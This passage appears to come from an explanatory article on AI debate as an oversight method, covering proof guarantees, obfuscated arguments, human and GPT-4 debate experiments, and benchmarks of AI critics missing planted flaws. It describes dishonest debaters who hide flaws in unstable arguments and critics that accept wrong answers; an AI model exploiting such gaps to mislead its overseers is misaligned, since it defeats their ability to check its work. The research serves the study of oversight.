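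Suppose that Alice tries the factoring trick. She divides the possible factors of a number into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows from the fast test that at least one range does contain a factor. Suppose that only one does and that neither debater can tell which. Bob says that exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This is consistent with his earlier statement that the number isn't prime, so step 4 gives Alice nothing on average. When she picks a range, his probability that it contains no factor is 0.9. If she bets that 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. She could do better only if she knew where the factor was.

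Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward low when she often gives wrong answers, without using too much more computation than she does. How much more depends on how many subclaims she makes per round. With q subclaims, Bob's computation includes a factor of q × 2³ᑫ, because he has to track every combination of answers. That factor is 128 for two subclaims, about 164,000 for five and more than 10 billion for ten, so Alice must use only a few subclaims per round. Bob also needs more computation when there are more rounds or when he needs greater precision.

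The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its method for constructing him is impractical because it needs the correct answers at every step. The proof also doesn't show that training would find him. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the protocol can still reward a wrong answer to a particular one.

### Arguments that break too easily

The guarantee for an honest Alice requires that she can answer every subclaim correctly and that her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. If two-thirds of all studies support a drug, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all of its subclaims to be true, ρ equals the number of subclaims.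 An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem that the 2026 version corrects.

Without stability, Bob could cheat an honest Alice. He could deny a true conclusion while lowering his probability for each of its many subclaims only slightly, so she would never catch him in a large error.

By this measure, the obvious argument that the hospital plan is safe is very fragile. It needs all 44,850 pairs to be compatible, so ρ is 44,850. Repeatedly splitting the list in half gives a ρ of only 2 in each round, but it takes 16 rounds, and the fragility multiplies to 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Even if the plan failed only with three clashes, ρ would be 14,950. An honest Alice with a safe plan would have no guarantee of winning with this argument. The claim that the plan is unsafe needs only one clashing pair, sections 12 and 241, and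 is perfectly stable. The protocol is therefore much better suited to confirming a clash that Alice has found than to confirming that there are none.

Barnes made a broader version of this objection in the comments on a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*. She admired the technical work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. She argued that a judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated, and that the problem she had originally posed was how to do this without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same. She wrote that arguments that need every step to be correct are "out". Jacob Pfau replied that most people who knew about the problem would probably find the result significant, if they hadn't already realised that the problem affected only which true claims debate could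 confirm.

Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also accept that the protocol rejects some true claims, because it can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable. They consider this the safer mistake. They also argue that people should distrust a conclusion that depends very precisely on many fuzzy human judgements. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and use this kind of debate for other claims.

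That defence is persuasive for a review of drug studies but harder to accept for a hospital plan, where one forgotten dependency can cut off the power. However, Alice needs only one stable argument, and it doesn't have to be the list of pairs. For software, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a broad set of tests that together show a program is likely to work, even if no single test is decisive. Several realistic rehearsals of the changeover weekend might similarly show that the plan is likely to work, though they would provide little evidence about conditions that nobody rehearsed.

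### A critic that only has to sample

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and answers each one. Bob then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in those answers, using a measure equivalent to ρ. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that subclaim. At the end, the judge checks a single claim.

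Suppose Alice says 66 of 99 papers support a modelling assumption. If fewer than half do, at least 17 of the 66 don't. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing anything about the papers, and have a better than one-in-four chance of choosing a false claim. If Alice instead says that only 50 support it, one false claim could overturn the majority, and Bob can reject her argument as too sensitive.

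Over d rounds, the chance of catching a false answer is at least 1/ρᵈ. With three rounds, 99 subclaims in each and a ρ of 4, this minimum is 1 in 64, and 300 repetitions would catch the false answer about 99% of the time. An exhaustive check would cover all 970,299 claims at the bottom of the argument.

This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two main ways. Its guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy can depend in complicated ways on Alice's. Under this protocol, an honest Alice still has to know the answers to her subclaims and divide up the problem in a way that isn't too sensitive. Bob has to understand how the argument fits together, but he no longer has to find the flaw, which the 2018 proof required.

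Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgement as a black box can do much better. Their lower bound counts all the questions that Bob and the judge ask between them, including those that Bob answers by predicting what a person would say. For the 44,850 pairs, being right 95% of the time takes at least 40,365 questions. Unlike the argument about orthogonal vectors, this bound doesn't depend on the hypothesis refuted in October 2026. A critic with an index of facts can still beat the bound, because it uses the fact that sections 12 and 241 both mention generator B rather than treating each pair as a separate black box.

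### Flaws that are hidden and flaws that are far apart

The clash over generator B is hard to find because the two sections are far apart, not because anyone hid it, and the amount of computation needed to search for it is known in advance. The 2023 theorem on doubly-efficient debate fits this case best. If the debaters have enough computing power to compare every pair of sections, the honest side can expose the clash and the judge still reads very little.

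A dishonest debater can make the search much bigger. Splitting the possible factors of RSA-2048 into ranges is easy, but neither debater can search them. Prover-estimator debate and the protocol by Li and colleagues both address this case by not requiring Bob to do the search, which works only when the argument is stable. An accidental clash can cause the same problem if the plan is too large for any debater to make all the comparisons, so the size of the search matters more than whether the flaw was intentional.

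A flaw is harder to deal with when the debater who made the argument can find it and the critic can't. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who drafted New York laws containing a few phrases that gave him enormous power. The legislators who voted for the laws didn't notice those phrases. When a commenter asked about such cases, Irving answered that his and Brown-Cohen's proof, like the 2018 proposal, needs debaters of similar ability. Chen and colleagues consider this a weakness of debate in general, since the two sides may not be equally able in practice.

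The 2023 theorem avoids some of this difficulty because Alice has to write out every step and Bob only has to be able to check each one. Li and colleagues' procedure avoids more of it because Bob picks subclaims at random, so a cleverer Alice can't steer him away from the false ones. She can still benefit from a gap in the procedure.

The lifts that have no power on the changeover weekend are an example. Nobody can see that problem without reading sections 12, 30 and 150 together, so a person who sees only two of them could honestly answer "no conflict". All 44,850 of Alice's answers would then be correct, and Bob would have no false step to point to. He could object only if the procedure also covered groups of three sections, which would add nearly 4.5 million questions.

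## Debate experiments in which the honest side missed the evidence

The honest debater sometimes loses in experiments, although in the proofs it either finds the flaw or follows a procedure that does not require it to search. A few researchers have studied why it loses.

In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, a debater's search for evidence was unlikely to fail. Irving and colleagues gave their debaters a tree search, which tries sequences of moves, mostly the promising ones. Each picture has 784 pixels, so with 10,000 trial continuations per move, a debater could try every pixel on the judge more than a dozen times before choosing one. Even when the debaters could reveal only four pixels instead of six, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

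Most of the lies that still worked passed a digit off as an 8 or a 9, and Irving and colleagues suspected that the rules of their experiment were the cause. The best evidence against an 8 may be a dark pixel where an 8 would have a stroke. The honest debater could see that pixel but couldn't show it, because debaters could reveal only lit pixels.

### Stories the judge could not read

In the experiments that Michael and colleagues ran at New York University in 2023, people searched for the evidence. They debated questions about science fiction stories averaging roughly 5,000 words (6,300 tokens, counting punctuation marks). The questions came from an existing reading test. The researchers kept those that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that every reader with unlimited time got right. They also dropped any question that readers thought one or two sentences of context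 could settle. Answering the remaining questions resembles finding a cross-cutting flaw, because the answer usually depends on more than one passage.

Two debaters read the story, and one argued for the right answer while the other argued for the most tempting wrong one. The judge had not read the story and saw only their arguments and quotations. Each turn was limited to 750 characters, including at most 250 characters of quotation, and the software marked genuine quotations so that the judge could rely on them. After each round the judge could ask questions, then either stop or accept a small points penalty to continue. Twelve of the 19 participants came from the university's debate team.

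Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates. Michael and colleagues compared this with 96 sessions in which the judge talked to a single adviser, who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges in those sessions were right 74% of the time. The researchers put the best achievable score at about 92.5% because some of the questions were arguable or faulty. The debaters needed to reveal only 3.5% of the story on average, or less than 1,000 characters.

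One of the transcripts they chose to publish resembles the hospital example. In "The Cool War", a Russian spy called Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cuban agents, and the question is why. The right answer is that he wants them as scapegoats. During the sale, he slips one of the Cubans' invoices into his pocket. Much later he drops it in a stolen car, and later still an official reports that the Cubans are under arrest and say a "fat little Russian" framed them.

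The honest debater opened with the arrest and the accusation of framing. The judge put 70% on the wrong answer. In the next round the debater linked the "fat little Russian" to Pashkov, who had described himself as short and fat when somebody asked his hospital gown size. The judge then put 60% on the right answer. In the third round the debater quoted the line about the stolen car, and the judge went to 99%.

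Another judge faced the same question with only a dishonest adviser. This judge also read about the invoice going into Pashkov's pocket, but the adviser never quoted the line in which he leaves it in the stolen car, and without that line the invoice means very little. The judge pressed for more and asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, but neither request moved the judge far from an even split. The judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence.

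### The 24 wrong verdicts

Michael and colleagues tagged every debate that the judge got wrong by what had happened in it. A debate could have several tags. They report only percentages, which all fit a total of 24 debates, so the counts below are calculated from that total.

| What went wrong | Share of wrong verdicts | Debates, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater did not present important evidence when needed | 46% | 11 |
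| Judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% | 9 |
| Dishonest debater played to a false intuition of the judge's | 29% | 7 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 6 |
| Honest debater did not answer the other side | 21% | 5 |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4 |
| Judge stopped straight after changing sides | 8% | 2 |

Missing evidence is the most common tag, but it gives at most an upper estimate of how many of these debates failed because the honest debater didn't find the evidence. The tag would also apply to a debater who noticed the decisive passage but thought another was stronger, or who had no room for it within 250 characters. Overconfidence can lead a debater to leave evidence out too. In pilot debates, the debaters decided together when to stop, and they often stopped too early because the honest one overestimated how convincing its case was.

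The judge can also cause the omission by ending the debate too early. If the judge of "The Cool War" had stopped after one round, the verdict would have been wrong and the transcript would not have included the line about the stolen car. Anyone tagging that debate might reasonably have blamed the debater, even though the debater would have quoted the line two rounds later.

The published data do not distinguish debaters who overlooked a passage from those who were saving it for later. After each debate, the participants rated from 1 to 5 how effectively each side had used the evidence in the story, but a low rating fits either case. Anywhere from hardly any to all of the 11 debates could be search failures.

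The tags also cover only the debates that ended badly. The eleven debates are 7% of the 154, but in some of the 130 untagged debates, the honest debater may have missed the best passage and won with a weaker one. That does no harm when either passage would settle the question. In the hospital plan, however, only one pair of sections proves the clash over generator B, so a critic that misses the pair has no weaker evidence to use.

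The errors on the judge's side are easier to fix. Michael and colleagues count eight of the 24 judges as having stopped either after one round or immediately after changing their minds, assuming no debate had both tags. They suggest requiring one more round in such cases. This would take a few more minutes and give the honest debater another chance to present what it left out.

The sessions with a single adviser went wrong differently. In 52% of their wrong verdicts (about 13 of 25), the judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. An opponent who has read the same story and wants to win mostly solves this problem, but can't point out a passage that neither debater has noticed. Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, although researchers who had earlier run debates between people on physics problems did.

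### GPT-4 repeats itself

The same researchers also had GPT-4 play the debaters, with people still judging. GPT-4 had the whole story in its input but made poor use of it. The two GPT-4 debaters together produced 127 characters of new quotation per round, compared with 362 for human debaters, and 35% of what they quoted had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3% for humans. The judges' accuracy was 78% with two GPT-4 debaters and 80% with a single GPT-4 adviser, with no detectable difference between the two.

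In the GPT-4 debate about "The Cool War", both sides quoted the same sentence in each of their first five turns. In it, Pashkov says he favours any disturbance close to the United States. The honest side mentioned in its opening that Pashkov had framed the Cubans by leaving an invoice in a stolen car, but it didn't connect this to their arrest and went back to the sentence about disturbances. The judge asked for other plot points, then asked both sides to use up their quotation allowance, but got very little in response.

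This looks like a search failure, but GPT-4 may also have been bad at following the rules, since it repeated quotations after being told not to. Michael and colleagues say they may not have worked hard enough on the instructions. They tagged errors only in the sessions between people, so there is no count of how often GPT-4 left out decisive evidence.

### Critics that may agree

A debater who has to attack will always find something to say, which makes it hard to count the flaws it misses. Elasky and colleagues removed that requirement in their May 2026 experiments, where a critic read a proposer's answer and said whether it agreed. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, in which a model works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. Hidden tests or an exact solution showed whether each answer was correct, so agreeing with a wrong answer counts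 as missing a flaw.

The critics agreed with a wrong answer in 7% to 20% of all tasks. Most of the answers were right, so the critics missed a much larger share of the wrong ones. The table gives that share, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Critic and task | Answers that were wrong | Wrong answers the critic accepted | Right answers the critic rejected | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
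| Gemini 3.1 Pro, puzzles | 38% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, puzzles | 39% | 51% | 3% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, programs | 26% | 27% | 5% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, programs | 35% | 37% | 16% | 19% |
| gpt-oss-120B, programs | 32% | 53% | 4% | 21% |

The last column shows the measured chance that an answer was wrong after the critic accepted it. When the Gemini critic accepted an answer, that chance fell from 38% to 12%. Acceptance by gpt-oss-120B lowered it only from 32% to 21%, so a judge who heard no objection from that critic should still have been fairly worried.

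These rates probably depend on the instructions. In the programming debates, the critic was instructed to agree with any reasonable solution and warned that it would lose if it rejected one that the judge accepted. A critic rewarded only for successful attacks would presumably accept fewer wrong answers and reject more right ones. The figures may also slightly overstate the critics' performance, because a critic that rejected a wrong answer for a bad reason still counts as having caught it.

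Each task and its answer fit easily into the critic's input, so distance can't explain the misses. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus classify the critics' reasoning on four of the five pairings, and no person checked its labels. In 85% to 100% of the reviewed cases where a critic accepted a wrong answer, it had adopted the proposer's framing of the problem and checked the answer within it. Critics that judged correctly had nearly always worked out the problem themselves.

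A critic of the hospital plan could make the same mistake. Suppose section 12 ends with a checklist for the changeover weekend that covers delivering fuel, testing cables and warming up generator B. A critic that goes down the list will find every item sensible. It will have no reason to open the maintenance schedule unless it asks what else could stop the generator.

A critic did this well on one of the programming problems. The program had to build a tree with n nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given total. It rejected totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. For three nodes, it would therefore accept totals of 3 and 4, which are impossible. A judge working alone had approved the program after running through the examples in the problem statement. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked through a test of its own and rejected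 the program. The flaw was in a single line of code, and the critic supplied a fact about trees that appeared nowhere in the program.

The judge sometimes approved a flawed program even after the critic found the flaw. Another program printed the wrong number when its input was zero. The critic named that input, but the judge cited a nonexistent line of code as handling it and approved the program with 99% confidence. A count of the flaws the critic missed would not include this case.

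Elasky and colleagues found that replies after the critic's opening made no measurable difference to the judges' accuracy. This seems to conflict with the experience of the six judges in 2023 who stopped too soon. A likely reason is that the 2026 judges could see the whole task and answer from the start, so in later turns the debaters could only argue about what the judges could already see. In a debate over a hidden story, a debater can introduce a new passage in a later turn. The comparison is only suggestive, because the debaters were also different, people in one case and models in the other. It is still a reason not to limit debates to a single objection when the artifact is too long for the judge to read.

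The researchers mention writing that fails through inconsistency between sections as a place where debate might help. They did not test it.

### Debates with nothing to search

Carro and colleagues used two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, stronger debaters than those in the 2023 experiments, and gave them no document. The debaters argued from the model's existing knowledge of subjects such as supersonic airliners, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Human judges were more accurate after reading a debate than before, but about 42% were still wrong.

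Some of those judges may have needed a fact that the honest debater left out, and others may have read the right fact and disbelieved it. Comparing answers before and after the debate cannot distinguish these cases. The judges' confidence was somewhat related to their accuracy. In two of the experimental conditions combined, judges who reported at least 75% confidence after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. Low confidence could be a useful cue to ask for more evidence, but it would not reveal which evidence was missing. A judge may also be confident when evidence is missing, since someone judging the hospital plan who has heard no mention of generator B has no particular reason to feel unsure.

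In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) selected the facts for both sides beforehand, so the debate involved no search. Manipulative styles of argument still shifted human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points.

### Ten sections instead of 300

Of the material in these experiments, the stories used in 2023 come closest to a large artifact, but they are short. A 5,000-word story divided into 500-word sections has ten sections and 45 pairs of sections. The hospital plan has 44,850 pairs, about a thousand times as many. In chunk-by-chunk review, each of the thirty reviewers gets a share of the plan about as long as an entire story.

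The selection of questions made the search even easier. Every reader with unlimited time had answered them correctly, so a careful reader could find the evidence. Usually only two or three people read each story, and they debated several questions about it, so they had time to get to know it. The honest debater also had a specific question and a specific answer to support, and so knew what to look for. The critic of a hospital plan, by contrast, has to think of checking whether generator B is available on the changeover weekend, even though that would be the wrong thing to check in most plans.

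The share of text revealed doesn't carry over to the hospital plan either. Michael and colleagues took the 3.5% as a promising sign for bodies of knowledge too large for any judge to read in full. But 3.5% of the plan is more than 5,000 words, as much as a whole story. For the judge to read only as much as the judges in 2023 did, the debaters would have to pick out about one word in a thousand.

Neither the 84% accuracy on short stories nor the 11 debates with missing evidence shows how well debate would work on a whole novel or codebase. Debaters might do much worse on a longer text, or they might do better than its length suggests, since a model with a good index searches differently from a student with a story. Measuring this requires long artifacts in which the researcher already knows where the flaw is, and some record of whether a debater who didn't mention the flaw had noticed it.

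## Tests with planted flaws: how often reviewers find them

A researcher who plants a flaw knows where it is. To test a critic on the hospital plan, she could start from a version that experts consider sound and move generator B's annual service to the changeover weekend. The critic then reads the altered plan, and she checks whether it reports the clash. She can estimate the critic's detection rate by repeating this with many planted flaws.

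She also has to check that each planted flaw is a real flaw. If section 90 already provides for hiring a spare generator, moving the service date does no harm, and a critic is right not to object.

In most tests so far, a model reviews the work alone and lists what it finds, with no opponent and no reward for winning. The results show what a model could contribute to a debate, which may differ from what it would do in one. They also don't show whether a model that fails to report a flaw missed it or found it and left it out.

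### Plot holes in short stories

One of the earlier examples is the plot-hole test that Sclar and colleagues published in April 2025. To plant each plot hole, they had GPT-4 models rewrite a whole story as if a fact from its first act were false, then attached the rewritten second and third acts to the original first act. For example, a miller might have one daughter in the first act and two in the later acts. Human readers then rejected about 30% of the altered stories because they didn't contain a real plot hole. The researchers mixed the 207 that passed with 207 unaltered stories.

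On stories averaging 731 words, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right 76% of the time about whether a story had a plot hole, the same as a group of nine English students. On stories averaging about 2,700 words, nearly all the models did little better than chance, and the best, OpenAI's o1, was right 61% of the time.

Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. At its highest setting, o3-mini wrote more than five times as much reasoning as at its lowest, but its score for pointing to the right sentences fell from 0.52 to 0.47. Sclar and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often settled on a wrong idea about where the plot hole was and kept pursuing it. A critic reviewing the hospital plan could waste a lot of computation in the same way.

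A yes-or-no answer can also be correct even when the search for the flaw has failed. The program that compared sentences two at a time judged 53% of the short stories correctly, but it almost never pointed to the right sentences, which a debate judge would need.

Later models do far better at this kind of task, as GPT-5.6-sol did with the packets of 700 memos. Some recent models find nearly all contradictions planted 100,000 words apart, so researchers now have to plant subtler errors to tell good reviewers from bad ones.

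### A hundred errors in ten psychology papers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, drawing on a list of 62 error types. The models caught almost everything in his first set, so he made the test harder by deleting text as well as altering it. In one paper, for instance, he removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

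He then gave the papers to versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini and to two commercial review tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3, between March and June 2026. Newer models have come out since, so the overall pattern matters more than the ranking. Some of his results were:

| System | Errors caught, of 100 | Comments made |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
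| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 |

Together, all the systems caught 93 planted errors. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times each, and the extra runs caught no additional errors. He used an AI model to determine whether each comment matched a planted error, and he checked only some of the results by hand.

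For the hospital plan, a detection rate of 0.71 would lower a 20% risk of a flaw to about 7% when the critic reports none. The pooled rate of 0.93 would lower it to about 2%. Pooling helps a lot, but it would help much more if the systems missed errors independently. The chance of a given error escaping all eleven systems in Litvak's results would then be about 1 in 6,500, and together they would almost certainly have caught all 100 errors, whereas in fact all eleven missed the same seven.

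### Two copies of one critic

If a critic catches 71 of 100 planted errors and a second copy of it finds no others, a debate between the two copies still leaves 29 unfound. Two critics with the same catch rate that missed errors independently would together leave about eight.

Rerunning the same reviewer helped more in other experiments. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6 according to his logs. Two reviews by that same model, each in a fresh session, found a combined 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of the two with a review by a different model raised the total to 56.7%. About half of the errors that the same-model reviews found were caught by only one of them, so the second review did add to the total.

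This setup is fairly close to a debate in which one model both writes the plan and criticises it. Two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the outside reviewers, were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from having a better reviewer rather than a different one. That weakens the argument for using a different model as the critic.

A different model does not always find different flaws, either. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) compares five models as code reviewers. The models mostly found the same bugs, and adding a second model mainly added false alarms. None of the five found anything in 19 of the 150 code samples. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar mistakes when they come from the same developer or share an architecture, and when they are more accurate. If that last trend continues, finding a critic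 whose blind spots differ from the generator's will get harder as models improve.

### When the flaw is missing text

All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions. For one of them, he removed a paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of their pre-registration, the plan that researchers file before collecting data. Without those passages, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

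Suppose the hospital plan never mentions moving the blood bank, but all 300 sections are sound and no two contradict each other. A critic has no passage to quote, and to confirm the omission by reading, a judge would have to go through the whole plan.

Debate lets the judge check a claimed omission while reading very little of the plan. The critic can state that no section covers the blood bank. If one does, the generator can quote it and win, so its failure to produce a quotation is good evidence that the critic is right. The critic's task is harder, because it has to think of the blood bank with nothing in the plan to prompt it. An index of the plan's facts wouldn't help, since it has no entry for something the plan leaves out.

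In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder it is for AI reviewers to catch omissions than additions or alterations. They used notes of medical consultations, where the transcript shows what the note should contain. For each test they made two versions of a note, one sound and one with a single error, and had an AI judge score both against the transcript. When the error was an addition or alteration, the judge gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the judge's design and counting ties as half. When the error was a deleted fact, the figure was only 50% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

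Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several verdicts didn't produce a usable detector. The judges improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, which let them search for specific facts instead of for anything that might be missing. A single prompt using this procedure flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the sound ones. A version with a separate check for every fact flagged 24.6% and 2.7%, respectively. Both did badly when the note still mentioned the deleted fact elsewhere.

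So even the better method missed more than six in ten, although it had a transcript to work from. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an easier version of the task, with the original and shortened texts side by side, and the models of the time still performed poorly. A critic reviewing a hospital plan has neither a transcript nor an original, so it would need a list from somewhere else, such as an inventory of every department in the old building, to check that the plan moves each of them.

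People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough.

Some omissions do create a contradiction. Sclar and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku summarise a story in which a dragon begins a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him and he chases a prince. The summary left out the waking, so the dragon chased the prince while he was supposed to be asleep. A critic could quote the passages about the sleep and the chase, just as it would quote sections 12 and 241.

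### Errors in AI research papers

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted errors meant to undermine the main claims of papers accepted at a 2025 machine-learning conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 listed each paper's claims, and the same model then altered the text so that one of them no longer held. The November 2025 test contains 713 papers, each with one planted error. Reviewers could name up to ten suspect passages, in order of importance.

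GPT-5 did best. The planted error was among the ten passages it listed 39.1% of the time, among the first three 19.2% of the time, and first 9% of the time. A debate that allows one short objection is more like counting only the first passage than counting all ten. GPT-5 may have ranked a real error already in the paper above the planted one, but a critic in a debate would face the same choice.

These rates are low partly by design. Xi and colleagues had models plant the errors, then discarded any error that the same model could find when it read the altered paper afresh. After all their filters, only 39% of the errors planted by Gemini and 7% of those planted by GPT-5 remained. The 39.1% therefore doesn't measure how often GPT-5 would find an ordinary mistake.

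The filter also provides some evidence about reruns. GPT-5 had already missed all 265 of its own errors that made it into the test. When it read the finished papers with different instructions, it found 31% of the errors. The scoring was more lenient the second time, which accounts for some of the difference. Even so, a second copy of a model may be more useful when it reads the work in another form than when it repeats the first review.

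In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tested their error checker on planted errors before applying it to real papers. The checker uses GPT-5 first to look for mistakes and then to discard false alarms. They made three altered copies of each of five papers of their own and planted six errors in every copy, 90 in total. The checker found 60% of them. It did best on mathematical errors, at 66.7%, and worst on cross-references, at 53.8%.

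The cross-reference errors were wrong pointers, such as a sentence that sends the reader to Table 3 when the figures are in Table 4, so the result doesn't really measure how often reviewers find cross-cutting flaws. A reviewer has to look in two places to notice a wrong pointer, but the pointer shows where to look, and the reviewer doesn't have to work out what two distant claims imply together. With only 90 errors in four categories, the gap between the categories could also be due to chance.

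In the audit itself, published in December 2025, the checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper across 2,500 published AI papers. People examined 316 of its flags and confirmed 263, or 83%. If that share and the 60% detection rate held for all the papers, the average paper would contain about 4.7 × 0.83 / 0.6 = 6.5 mistakes, most of them minor. This assumes that the checker finds natural mistakes as easily as planted ones.

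In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) came closer to testing cross-cutting flaws. He planted 145 errors in 55 papers and left evidence against each one elsewhere in the paper. For example, the abstract might claim a speed-up of 2.5 times while the results still gave 2.25. Two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors when he asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when he also told them to check the abstract against the results and the figures against the text.

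Both rates are poor, and current models would probably do better. But the models had the same papers and abilities in both conditions, so nearly half of what they found with the extra instruction depended on being told to compare distant parts of a paper. A debater trained to win may or may not learn to do this without the instruction.

### Estimating what two critics missed

Planting flaws lets a judge measure how often a critic finds them. A judge can also compare two critics' lists of natural flaws to estimate how many both missed.

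Suppose critic A finds 30 flaws in a plan, critic B finds 24, and 18 of these are on both lists. Together they have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 flaws. We can use B's list to estimate what share of the flaws A finds. A found 18 of the 24 flaws on B's list, or 75%. If A also found 75% of all the flaws in the plan, the plan has about 30 / 0.75 = 40 flaws, and about four are on neither list.

The mathematician George Pólya proposed this estimate for proofreaders in 1975. In general, if there are e errors and the two readers find them with probabilities p and q, the first should find about a = pe, the second about b = qe, and both should find about c = pqe. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives

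estimated number of errors = ab / c.

Klazar (2025) proved in *Cardinalities in proofreading* that the estimate is nearly always close when the number of errors is large enough. For readers who find 75% and 60% of errors, his bound guarantees an estimate within 10% of the truth 95% of the time only when there are at least about 53,000 errors. The estimate usually works with far fewer, but it is sensitive when the numbers are small. With 17 flaws in common instead of 18, the estimate would be 42, and with 19 it would be 38.

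The bigger problem is that the estimate assumes the two critics find flaws independently. Suppose the plan has 50 flaws, and ten of them are omissions that neither critic can see. The critics' lists are the same as before, so the estimate is still 40, and the judge expects four missed flaws when there are 14. The result is worst when the critics are perfect copies. If each finds the same 30 flaws, the estimate is 30 × 30 / 30 = 30, and the judge expects no missed flaws.

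The estimate is also too low when some flaws are easier to find than others, because both critics tend to find the easy ones. A judge should therefore usually treat it as a minimum. If the estimate suggests that many flaws remain, there is good reason to keep looking. An estimate of zero is only weak evidence that none remain, unless the critics tend to miss quite different flaws.

False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If six of the 30 flaws A reported aren't real, and B didn't report them, removing them lowers the estimate from 40 to 24 × 24 / 18 = 32. The judge has to check the lists before using the formula, which is a lot of work if they are long.

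The method needs a full list of flaws from each critic, which a debate with one short objection doesn't produce. A judge could instead count flawed plans in a large batch. If A correctly rejects 30 plans, B correctly rejects 24, and 18 plans are on both lists, then about 40 plans are flawed and both critics missed about four. A caught 18 of the 24 flawed plans that B caught, so A's estimated detection rate is 75%. The judge could use that rate in the formula for how much evidence a critic's silence provides, with the same allowance for shared blind spots.

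### Natural flaws and false alarms

Detection rates can fall sharply when the errors are real. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, had AI models plant 1,164 contradictions in 257 AI papers. Their best review system, built on Claude Sonnet 4, found more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a paper's main claims. When they tested it on papers that had been withdrawn because of real errors, it identified the error given as the reason for withdrawal in 16% of cases, or 26% when the researchers also counted similar complaints.

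The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. Most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics, and some of the authors' explanations were very vague. One mentioned only a flaw in Lemma 9. The review system had flagged that lemma but didn't get credit under the stricter rule. Still, the subject and the scoring probably don't explain the whole drop from over 70% to 26%.

There are good reasons to expect some drop. In a small sample, about a third of the contradictions didn't fit smoothly with the sentences around them, which could give them away. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) warns that errors written by AI may also be the kind that AI reviewers notice most easily. Nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real work. Litvak spread his errors across many types, so his systems would do worse on ordinary papers if omissions are more common there than in his test.

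Teo and colleagues also found that their system caught fewer contradictions the further a statement was from the paper's main claims in a map of the argument. They treat these more distant contradictions as less serious. In the hospital plan, however, a minor detail of the maintenance schedule, the date of generator B's service, cuts off the power.

High detection rates can also be misleading if nobody counts the false alarms. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* that a reviewer that flags every sentence gets a perfect score on a common measure of detection, because it flags every inconsistent one. Evaluators can prevent this by also measuring the share of flagged sentences that are inconsistent.

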